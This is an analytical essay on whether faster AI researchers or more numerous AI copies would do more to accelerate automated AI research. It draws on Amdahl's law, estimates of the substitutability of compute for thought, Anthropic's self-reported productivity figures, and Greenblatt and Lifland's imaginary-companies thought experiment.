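Tom Davidson has criticised the model. One defender accepts objections to using it to predict when advanced AI will arrive, but thinks it is still relevant to how fast progress would be afterwards. That distinction seems sensible, because before full automation the workforce is less likely to outgrow the methods for organising it. There may be little disagreement on the basic point. Chan and 21 co-authors, including Davidson, cite Trammell in their paper's supplement and accept that researchers must solve some problems in sequence.

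### Experiments and coordination

No laboratory could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell considers a model with ten trillion weights, each of which can only be 0 or 1. Such a model has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions. With today's storage, a structure that held them all would be so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better when they know how earlier attempts turned out.

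Each experiment also has steps that must run in order, because some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs a technical advance, such as faster chips, to shorten a single experiment.

Trammell's other reason for the limit is that researchers have to coordinate their thinking. Besides finding different useful work for everyone and fitting the results together, a million AI researchers would have to learn from one another and switch projects as some came to look more promising.

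A group of AI researchers that works ten times as fast can agree on a new plan in a tenth of the time, whereas the members of a larger group have more of each other's work to keep up with. Making researchers faster or adding more of them does not shorten a training run, unless whatever makes the researchers faster also speeds up the chips that run the experiments.

The ceiling can also reverse the earlier advice about buying speed. At λ = 0.5, faster copies were a good use of chips only if κ was below 2, and the first Claude fast mode, with a κ of about 3, was a bad buy. But suppose a laboratory has chips for 900 ordinary copies and can coordinate only 100. The other 800 would contribute nothing. It could give each of the 100 copies nine times the chips instead, and even with κ at 3 they would run about 2.1 times as fast. If experiments don't hold them up, progress would be 2.1 times as fast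 too. (The laboratory might do better still by using the spare chips for experiments.)

### Trying things in turn

Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI could do research. A project manager with several possible designs can try them all at once, which is quick, or one at a time, which lets her stop as soon as one works. Nelson, in his work on Air Force projects, thought the case for trying designs in parallel was clearest when a project sought a large technical advance.

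In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) reviewed Nelson's work and his own, and found that it pays to support more approaches when the potential benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. Combining parallel and sequential attempts, by trying several approaches at once and then running another round if they failed, earned higher profits, but further rounds made little difference.

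To see why a mixture does well, suppose there are ten designs, each of which costs $1 million and takes a month to try, and has a 20% chance of working. Every plan below has an 89% chance of finding at least one that works.

| Plan | Average cost | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at once | $10 million | 1 month | 1 month |
| Two rounds of five | $6.6 million | 1.3 months | 2 months |
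| One at a time | $4.5 million | 4.5 months | 10 months |
| One at a time, ten times as fast | $4.5 million | 2 weeks | 1 month |

Two rounds of five cost a third less and take only about ten days longer on average. The last row assumes that the tests speed up along with the staff and that a fast attempt costs no more than a slow one. If both hold, the fast team never finishes later than ten parallel teams and spends less than half as much on average.

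The designs in this example are independent, so a failure rules out only one design. In research, you can often use one result to choose what to test next. Suppose one of 1,024 successive changes to a program introduced a bug, and testing any version for the bug takes a day. One programmer can find the change in ten days by testing the middle version, ruling out half the changes, and repeating with the rest. Three programmers can test three versions a day, leaving a quarter of the changes each time, so they need five days. Finishing in two days would take 31 programmers, and finishing in one would take 1,023.

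A million programmers would need one day, the same as 1,023. Here λ is about 0.63 when the team grows from one to three, averages 0.33 between one and 1,023, and is zero after that. One programmer would match the team of 1,023 if she and her tests ran ten times as fast. At twenty times normal speed, she would finish in half a day, which no number of programmers working at normal speed could do.

Computation has similar limits. One processor needs about a million steps to add up a million numbers. Half a million processors could add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in twenty rounds. But to simulate colliding billiard balls, you generally need to know where the balls are now before you can work out the next collision. In 2025, machine-learning researchers proposed the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which is that some problems need calculations done in sequence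 and that extra parallel computing cannot substitute for them.

Theorists strongly suspect that such problems exist but haven't proved it. Even if the problems do exist, a scientist may not have to solve them in their hardest form. For example, an astronomer can use a formula to find where a planet orbiting a single star will be in a century, without calculating its position on the days in between. So the hypothesis supports the idea that more copies can't replace faster ones on some tasks, but it doesn't show how many research tasks are like that.

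Trammell suggests looking at the history of a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. If each of two improvements cuts training time by the same proportion with or without the other, different teams could have found them at the same time. If the second helps only once the first is in place, they probably had to be found in that order. This method would be much cheaper than an experiment with thousands of AI agents, but it could miss some cases where order mattered, because an improvement that works well by itself may have occurred to someone only after they saw an earlier one.

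Some people think their own field is already close to this limit. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has claimed that researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, do not "stack", meaning that adding more of them adds little progress. His opinion is hard to check because alignment researchers have no agreed measure of progress. If he is right, λ in that field is close to zero, and a laboratory that already has plenty of AI researchers would gain more from making them faster than from adding more.

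### Copies of the same researcher

Adding AI copies could stop helping sooner than adding people, because the copies think alike. Trammell compares a hundred Einsteins with an Einstein and a Bohr. The result depends on how likely the researchers are to share a mistake. Suppose Einstein's assumptions have a 50% chance of ruling out the right answer to a problem. A hundred copies of him would still have a 50% chance of failing. If Bohr has the same chance of being misled, independently of Einstein, the chance that both fail is 25%.

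There is also a limit to what researchers gain by pooling their judgement when their errors are correlated. If the errors of n equally good researchers have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent researchers. With ρ at 0.5, the average of a hundred copies of an AI researcher is about as accurate as that of two independent researchers, and the average of a million copies is barely more accurate. With ρ at 0.1, a hundred copies match about nine independent researchers, and no number of copies can match more than ten. These figures apply to forecasts and other judgements that can be averaged. Copies that divided up a hundred coding jobs would lose much less from correlated errors.

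The issue came up in a forum discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper Davidson co-wrote defending the idea that AI could set off very rapid technological progress. His co-author imagined a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented AI researcher. Her copies wouldn't bring a company new training or backgrounds, but they could retrain and come up with new ideas, as engineers do now. A company that hired ordinary engineers instead would have to settle for weaker candidates as it grew.

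The critic agreed that a few Avas would contribute roughly in proportion to their number, but thought that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all her blind spots. Both views could be right, because they concern different numbers of copies. The critic's point is more relevant to a workforce of millions.

Trammell's own reply is that he expects developers to make AI teams more varied. They could train copies on different material, or let each copy keep learning from its own work until it had its own opinions. He calls the current lack of variety a severe limitation, so he is predicting what investment could achieve.

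This reply is in some tension with the advantage copies have in sharing what they know. A thousand copies that start with the same notes and read each other's results every minute will waste little time on duplicated experiments, but they are also likely to favour the same next experiment. A laboratory could keep some groups apart for a few weeks and compare results later, but it would then have to accept some duplicated work, as human science does.

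A group of researchers can be preferable to a single faster one because its members have varied viewpoints. Speed doesn't add variety, because an Einstein who thinks a hundred times as fast still has Einstein's assumptions. But ten identical copies of an AI researcher also share the same assumptions, so they don't have this advantage over one copy that is ten times as fast. A laboratory would have to make its copies different to gain it.

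## Research steps that do not run faster

A laboratory would still have to wait for experiments, however varied its AI researchers were. In the ten-step chain, thinking ten times as fast cut the project only from 200 days to 110, because the tests still took 100 days. The effect depends on how much of a project's time such steps take up and whether researchers can do useful work while they wait.

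### Amdahl's law

Suppose a share f of a job runs s times as fast and the rest keeps its old pace. If the job used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − f and the faster part takes f/s, so:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The steps that do not run faster limit how much a whole project can speed up. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about programs that can use extra processors for only part of their work. Suppose thinking takes up 80 days of a 100-day research project and becomes 50 times as fast. The thinking then takes 1.6 days and the other work still takes 20, so the project finishes in 21.6 days, about 4.6 times as fast as before.

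| Share of time spent thinking | Thought 10 times as fast | Thought 50 times as fast | Thought takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

When thinking is fifty times faster, as in the second row, the project spends 93% of its time on steps that have not changed. Doubling the speed of thought again would raise the project's overall speed-up only from 4.6 times to 4.8 times, while halving the length of the other steps would raise it to 8.6 times.

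Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* treats that estimate as reasonable. Under Amdahl's law, this speed-up of ten to twenty times is possible only if the steps that don't get faster take up no more than 5% to 10% of the time biological research takes today, which seems low for a field that works with living things.

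Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays fixed. The usual reply is Gustafson's law, by which extra capacity can go into a bigger job instead of a quicker one. If a drug trial will take three years regardless, a company's faster researchers could compare a thousand candidate drugs beforehand instead of ten. The trial would take just as long but test a better drug.

### One fast researcher against ten

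Waiting seems to favour additional researchers over faster ones. Let w be the share of a project's time that an ordinary researcher spends waiting, and suppose a researcher who thinks ten times as fast works on one project at a time. She progresses 1 / (w + (1 − w)/10) times as fast as an ordinary researcher. With λ at 0.5, ten ordinary researchers progress √10, or about 3.2, times as fast as one. The fast researcher therefore outpaces the ten only if w is below about 0.24. If waiting takes up half the project, she progresses about 1.8 times as fast as one ordinary researcher, which is slower than the group of ten.

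The table gives the most waiting that a speed-up can bear before the same multiple of researchers would do better.

| λ | Twofold | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% | 11% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 59% | 39% |

If a researcher spends a share w of her time waiting on steps that do not run faster, speeding up the rest of her work can never make her progress more than 1/w times as fast. The equation has no such limit on the progress from adding researchers. The larger the speed-up, therefore, the less waiting it takes for faster researchers to contribute less than additional ones would.

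This comparison is unfair to her, though, because the ten researchers presumably have a test bench each, while she has to sit idle whenever her one test is running. With ten benches, she could keep ten projects going, as she did with the ten ideas earlier. If each project alternates a day of thought at ordinary speed with a day-long test, the ten researchers complete a round on every project in two days. She needs 1.1 days (a tenth of a day's thought, then the test), which makes her 1.8 times as fast as the whole team.

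If the test took 99 days instead of one, the team would need 100 days for a round and she would need 99.1. Long waits therefore nearly erase her advantage over ten people with the same equipment, but they don't make her slower than the team.

The 24% threshold therefore applies only where something stops her from running several projects at once. She might have one bench while the team has ten, or lose too much time whenever she switches projects. An AI system that can store its working notes and reload them exactly should be able to switch projects more easily than a person.

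### Slow experiments and scarce equipment

The fast researcher had enough benches, but many laboratories don't. A shortage of equipment has different effects from a long wait, and Chan and colleagues list the two separately among the things that might hold back automated AI research. Experiments need chips, and some processes take a long time even with enough chips. The most important of these processes seems to be training a leading model, which can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much such delays would limit progress.

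A laboratory with 1,000 chips can complete an average of one experiment a day if each experiment needs 100 chips for ten days. Buying another 1,000 chips would double that rate, but each experiment would still take ten days. Replacing the original chips with ones twice as fast would also double the rate, and would cut the time per experiment to five days.

A fast researcher can work on other projects during the ten-day delay, but the limit of one experiment a day applies equally to her and to any number of ordinary researchers. Once the chips are in constant use, extra thinking, whether from faster researchers or more of them, helps only by making each experiment more useful.

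Chips for experiments are only one possible constraint. Cunningham and colleagues also consider human labour, data, the chips that run the AI researchers and the chips that train new models. Whether a shortage of any one of these would hold back AI research depends on how easily the others can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. For thought and experiment compute, a standard formula is:

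research effort = (γ · C^ρ + (1 − γ) · T^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

C is experiment compute, T is the amount of effective thought, and γ is the weight on compute. With compute fixed, research effort has a ceiling when σ is below 1, however much thought is added. When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. At exactly 1, the formula becomes C^γ · T^(1−γ), and each doubling of thought less than doubles effort.

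Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses a σ of 0.7 from a study of labour and machinery in American factories. The next table uses that value, gives thought and chips equal weight, and assumes that thought is proportional to n^λ · s, with λ = 0.5. The entries are multiples of the original rate of progress.

| Increase | More researchers | Faster researchers |
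|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 times | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Whether or not chips are a constraint, a tenfold speed-up helps as much as having a hundred times as many researchers. When chips are a constraint, neither helps very much.

### What AI companies bought

Factories are a poor guide to AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies.

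Their method relies on the fact that computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Suppose its relative price halves. A company that responds by using twice as much computing per researcher still divides its budget as before, which implies that σ is 1. If it uses four times as much, σ is 2, and computing is taking the place of people. If it uses only 41% more, σ is 0.5, and extra computing is not much use without extra people. The equation is:

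ln(C/L) = σ · ln(pay / price of computing) + a constant

Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. They took staff numbers from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Pay data came from company accounts where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They used the cost of renting chips as the price of computing.

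The hardest quantity to find was how much computing each company used for experiments. It was assumed to be a third of the estimated computing the company had used to train its models. That ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024, and it was applied to every company in every year.

The estimate of σ from this data was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. That would mean researchers can make up for a shortage of chips quite easily, for example by designing experiments more carefully.

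They then tried a version in which the input is the number of *large* experiments instead of the amount of computing. An idea that improves a small model may not help one that is thousands of times larger, so as a company's best models grow, its experiments may have to grow too. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in theory, but this estimate is well within the margin of error of zero. If σ is zero, extra thought achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

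Both results reflect the growing share of research budgets that companies spend on computing. A unit of computing became cheaper relative to pay. If companies bought so much more of it that their total bill rose, it was probably replacing something else. A large experiment, however, became more expensive. If the price of computing falls to a tenth of what it was while the biggest models come to need a thousand times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs a hundred times as much as before. Companies that spend more on something as its price rises probably can't do without it.

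Neither version is clearly better. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the version with raw computing, but they note that if it were correct, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer. The version with large experiments has a more basic problem. If experiments always use a third as much computing as training does, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, so the data contain no variation in one of the two inputs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. It accounts for 98% of the variation, but this close fit is less impressive than it looks because the same training figures appear on both sides of the equation.

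The higher estimate isn't stable either. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their alternative calculations as qualitatively similar, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they changed how they worked out the price of computing. The new figure is below 1, but too close to it to rule out a value of 1.

Purchases may also not reveal σ at all. Companies may stockpile chips for future products or receive them as part of an investor's deal, in which case their purchases are weak evidence of what research needs. No company in the sample could hire researchers who worked faster than humans, so the data can't show whether someone who thinks ten times as long about each experiment would need fewer experiments.

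If σ is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, Whitfill and Wu calculate that AI progress could keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning that each advance made the next one easier. They find that implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to produce explosive progress.

### How low the ceiling might be

Estimates of σ from other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Forethought gives thought and chips equal weight and calculates the maximum speed of AI software progress for different values of σ.

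| σ | Fastest progress, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |

Forethought considers a ceiling below ten implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. One reason is that the economic studies mostly observed the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas AI could increase the amount of thought thousands of times over. Another is that studies covering longer periods tend to find higher values, perhaps because people gradually invent ways of working that make better use of whatever has become abundant. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in this way within days or weeks.

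Forethought's most interesting argument is that it sees no sign of progress in algorithms slowing, even though large experiments have become scarcer. Over the past decade, the biggest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so fewer and fewer experiments near that size were possible. If such experiments were the real limit, progress should have slowed. The number of researchers was also rising, which might have hidden a slowdown, but if σ were near zero, extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. The argument therefore counts against Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate, but much less against a value such as 0.7.

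The judgement about ceilings is harder to assess because it draws on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. The ceilings also depend on the assumption that thought and chips limit research equally today, which gives each a weight of 0.5. At a σ of about 0.71, this puts the ceiling at roughly 6. A weight of 0.3 on chips would give 20, and a weight of 0.7 would give 2.4.

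Even within Forethought's preferred range for σ, the speedups differ widely when the increase in thought is large. A thousand times as much thought would speed up progress 32-fold if σ were 1 and about tenfold if it were 0.83. With 100,000 times as much, the speedups would be 316-fold and 20-fold.

### Benjamin Jones's model

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) divides research into many tasks instead of two inputs. (Benjamin Jones is not the Charles Jones whose equation gives λ and β.) In this model, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, its productivity per dollar on those tasks, and how badly one slow task holds back the rest. The rate of progress is an average of the output on all the tasks, dominated by the lowest values. In the paper's main examples, it is the harmonic mean, which is also the average behind Amdahl's law and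 corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and two-thirds on people, roughly the split in American research, and the machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. With the harmonic mean, if the laboratory had divided its budget well, the machines' tasks caused a third of the delay. Removing that delay makes research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also move the money it spent on those tasks to the others. This raises spending on the others by a factor of 1.5 and speeds up research by another factor of 1.5, making it 2.25 times as fast overall.

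| What happens | Rate of progress, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| All existing machine tasks become infinitely productive | 2.25 |
| Only half of the machine tasks do, because the rest need microscopes, telescopes and so on | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks do, and AI takes over a quarter of human tasks | 4 |
| All machine tasks do, and AI takes over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

In this model, the number of tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. Even infinitely productive AI would have to take over more than half of the human tasks to make progress ten times as fast. If machines already did half of all tasks and became only a hundred times as productive, the 225 in the last row would fall to about 59.

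The model measures productivity per dollar, so it treats one copy that runs twice as fast the same as two copies for the price of one. It also assumes that money saved on one task can speed up another. That is reasonable if the remaining task is interviewing patients, since the laboratory can hire more interviewers. But if the remaining task is waiting a year to see whether the patients recover, a single project gets only the first factor of 1.5.

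His evidence for the harmonic mean comes mainly from an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The study compared teams with different people, rather than laboratories with different machines. He also points out that his computer takes a minute to solve a large regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, was a huge advance on one task, but he says it has not by itself done much to speed up drug design as a whole.

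These are good examples of what happens when a machine takes over one task, but they are weaker evidence about a system that could take over most tasks, the case where his own model gives 225. All these figures also describe the immediate effect, before β begins to slow progress again.

### How long the steps take

How much waiting matters varies enormously between fields, and even within one. A simple way to compare fields is to estimate how many times a year a researcher could run a test, look at the result and run another if thinking took no time.

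| Step | Typical length | Most rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training a very small language model | 5 minutes | About 100,000 |
| Growing bacteria overnight | 1 day | 365 |
| Breeding a generation of mice | 10 weeks | 5 |
| Training a leading AI model | 3 months | 4 |
| Following patients for five years | 5 years | 0.2 |

Few steps in mathematics belong in the table, because the only long wait is for somebody to check a proof. If the proof is written in a suitable formal language, a computer can check it, often within minutes. If it is in ordinary prose, other mathematicians have to read it, which may take months. Faster thinkers who could check each other's work would avoid most of that delay.

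Checking whether a program works is nearly as quick, because automated tests commonly finish in seconds or hours. Finding out whether people like the program takes longer, because they have to use it first.

AI research appears twice in the table. A researcher who tests ideas on tiny models can complete more rounds in a four-hour morning than one who tests them on leading models could in ten years. This gap is why the disagreement about large experiments matters so much. AI research resembles software if results from small models carry over to large ones, and is closer to breeding mice if they don't.

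Biology experiments have to wait for cells and animals to grow, and a mouse takes just as long to mature however fast the researcher thinks. More researchers can breed more mice at once, but so can one fast researcher with enough cages and help looking after the mice.

Clinical trials are the extreme case, because they often measure what happens to patients over time. Enrolling more patients can sometimes shorten a trial. If 2% of patients have a heart attack each year, following 10,000 people for one year produces as many heart attacks to compare as following 2,000 people for five. But the one-year trial can't reveal a side effect that takes four years to appear. There are also delays after the research is done. Chan and colleagues point out that even if AI designed vaccines much faster, people would still have to manufacture them, distribute them and give them to people one at a time.

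### Ways round a bottleneck

Running smaller experiments is the most promising way to save chips and time in AI research. Developers already predict some properties of large models from the results of very small ones. Chan and colleagues think further research could improve these predictions, but warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales.

A small experiment can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose one idea in ten works at full size, so a laboratory has to run ten full tests for each success. Now suppose it first tries every idea on a small model, where 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones pass. Out of a hundred ideas, eight good ones and eighteen bad ones pass. The laboratory then needs 26 full tests for eight successes, or about three for each.

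It could also stop tests early. If a failure becomes obvious a quarter of the way through, the eighteen bad ideas use only as much computing as 4.5 full tests. The computing needed per success falls to about 1.6 full tests, less than a sixth of what it was, even though many of the small experiments give wrong results. But every good idea still needs one full test, so no amount of screening could reduce the computing per success by more than a factor of ten. A laboratory that already chooses its experiments well has less to gain.

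While an experiment runs, a faster researcher can get through more successive steps of reasoning than additional researchers can. A researcher who thinks fifty times as fast as a human can do 500 days' worth of thinking during a ten-day experiment. She can work out what each possible result would mean and what to try next, building each conclusion on the one before. Fifty ordinary researchers can do the same total amount of thinking, but they have only ten days to build on each other's conclusions. How much this advantage helps depends on how much anyone can work out before the result is in.

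Developers may also be able to avoid long training runs. They can improve an existing model through further training and better tools instead of starting again, or use more efficient methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either approach can go. A laboratory might instead use its efficiency gains to train a larger model for just as long, and still wait three months. Any such wait would lengthen the loop in which AI builds better AI.

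More efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a laboratory can train a model of a given ability with half the computing, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Forethought regards this as a serious weakness in the argument that a fixed stock of chips would stop progress. The greater efficiency doesn't help if experiments have to grow in step with ever larger models.

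Outside AI research, the main hope for avoiding slow experiments is simulation. Engineers can try thousands of wing shapes on a computer before they build one, because the physics of air is well understood. Nobody understands the human body well enough to do the same for a new drug. AI could help build better simulators, but it would need measurements from real cells and patients, and more measurements to find the simulators' errors. Those measurements take as long as before. Simulations also need chips, and some processes are hard to simulate except one moment at a time, so a faster researcher may wait for the simulation instead of the experiment.

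## How much AI speeds up research now, and how much full automation might

Programmers who use AI also have to wait, though more often for colleagues than for experiments. An AI system may write a change to a program in minutes, but someone still has to decide whether the change is worth making, check it and release it to users.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Under Amdahl's law, a 180% increase in coding speed would raise releases by 30% if coding used to take up about 36% of the time behind a release and nothing else got faster. The real share could be quite different, because 180% was the largest increase they found, not the average.

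### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer, meaning proposed code changes that were added to the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

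Some of this increase might have happened without AI. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two stricter methods, which compare users only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The team thinks these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

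The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests doesn't measure how valuable the changes were.

Reviewing the changes was harder to speed up. The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company later had to undo didn't rise, which is some evidence that quality held up.

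Once developers started using AI, the company completed more changes each month, but pull requests spent roughly a tenth longer in review. That looks more like the effect of adding programmers than of making each one faster. A project in which each change depended on the one before would probably have gained much less than the monthly totals suggest.

Monthly spending on Claude Code, which became the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, so the tool's cost per pull request rose about twelvefold.

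He and colleagues consider this company an unusually favourable case because it didn't limit its engineers' use of AI. They cite earlier experiments in which AI made isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster, and a study in which AI made experienced open-source programmers 19% slower.

### Anthropic's figures for its own research

Evidence from AI companies is more relevant, because their programmers do AI research or build the tools for it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. This figure, like the others in the next table, is self-reported.

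| Measure | Result | Why it isn't the speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | More lines are not always more useful |
| Employees' estimates of their own output with AI | 4 times their output without it | People often overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Speed of a small training program after Claude rewrote it | 52 times the original | It is the program that runs faster, not the researcher |

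Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The fourfold figure is the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, and the company expects the true effect was somewhat lower.

The figure of 52 comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude made the program three times as fast on average. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test shows that Claude has become very good at this kind of work, but it doesn't measure how much sooner a research project would finish.

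In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching what the weak supervisor could do alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, and the agents reached 97%. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in an ordinary week. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

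Choosing what to do next is still harder for Claude than carrying out a plan. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, with information about how the work had turned out, judged the best model's suggestion better than the human choice 64% of the time. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

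Anthropic also found that human code review had become a bottleneck, as it had at the company that He and colleagues studied. In 2026 it reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration of its research. This is compatible with employees' belief that they were getting four times as much done. If their own work did go four times as fast, then by Amdahl's law the overall speed-up would stay below two as long as everything else had previously taken more than a third of the time.

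### Three imaginary companies

Nobody can yet measure what full automation would do. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies: SlowCorp (800 people with a week to work), NormalCorp (4,000 people with a year) and AutomatedCorp (200,000 AI researchers who do fifty years' work in a year). All three get the same total chip time, so SlowCorp has about 625,000 chips per employee during its week.

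Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. If so, he argues, AutomatedCorp should achieve at least ten times as much as NormalCorp, because the step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step down to SlowCorp. His best guess is about twenty times as much.

The argument allows for duplicated work by making the increase in researchers proportionally larger than the decrease. AutomatedCorp has fifty times as many researchers as NormalCorp, which has five times as many as SlowCorp. If λ is 0.7 for the smaller change and 0.3 for the larger one, each changes effective labour by a factor of about three.

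To explain why he expects symmetry, Greenblatt imagines aliens who have as much computing power as we do but think fifty times as slowly. They might assume that researchers working at our pace would just end up waiting for chips, as we might assume about researchers fifty times faster than us. Unless there is evidence that the benefits of extra labour run out at about the human pace, he sees no reason to expect a fiftyfold speedup from our pace to matter much less than the speedup from the aliens' pace to ours.

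### What the equation gives

We can use the growth equation to calculate how much of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed. If λ is 0.5, having fifty times as many researchers, each working fifty times as fast, multiplies effective labour by √50 · 50, or about 354. Ten million researchers at human speed, 2,500 times as many as NormalCorp has, would do the same amount of thinking but multiply effective labour by only √2,500, or 50.

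Neither figure is a forecast, because the stock of chips for experiments is fixed. The last two rows of the table account for this using the formula in which σ measures how easily thought can replace experiment compute, with equal weight on thought and experiment compute. All figures are multiples of NormalCorp's and leave out rising difficulty and differences in staff quality.

| | SlowCorp | AutomatedCorp | Ten million researchers at human speed |
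|---|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | 1/5 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Speed | 1/50 | 50 | 1 |
| Effective labour, with λ = 0.5 | 1/112 | 354 | 50 |
| Progress if σ is 1 | 1/11 | 19 | 7.1 |
| Progress if σ is 0.7 | 1/30 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

With σ at 1, the equation happens to match Greenblatt's guesses almost exactly. SlowCorp achieves about a tenth as much as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp achieves about twenty times as much as NormalCorp. Speed matters a great deal in this case, because the same amount of thinking by ordinary researchers would give a speed-up of only 7.1.

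At a σ of 0.7, SlowCorp does even worse, but AutomatedCorp achieves only 4.2 times as much as NormalCorp. AutomatedCorp would gain little from having faster researchers instead of more of them, because either workforce would be short of chips. So one can consistently think that SlowCorp would achieve almost nothing and that AutomatedCorp would achieve only a few times as much as NormalCorp.

Greenblatt and Lifland consider the possibility that NormalCorp has about the right balance of staff and chips, so that a large change in either direction would be wasteful. They compare it to a farm, which would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of the water, but would hardly benefit from a hundred times as much water without more land. Greenblatt doubts that this makes a big difference. The computing power available to AI researchers grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve or so years before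 he wrote, and extra computing power remained useful throughout. That would be surprising if research worked well only within a narrow range of ratios between people and chips.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replied that the number of experiments close to the size of the best models had not grown over that period. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ are based on the same distinction between experiments of that size and experiments in general.

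### Unfamiliar conditions

One commenter distinguished SlowCorp's shortage of labour from a second handicap, which is that research practice is adapted to today's ratio of people to chips. Only the shortage turns into an advantage for AutomatedCorp. Unfamiliar conditions would, if anything, slow AutomatedCorp too, although it would have plenty of researchers to work on the problem.

The commenter couldn't say how well SlowCorp would do in a world that had always had so little labour, and neither can anyone else. This considerably weakens the thought experiment, which depends on readers having a reliable intuition about SlowCorp. Much of that intuition may come from picturing today's employees with an impossible deadline.

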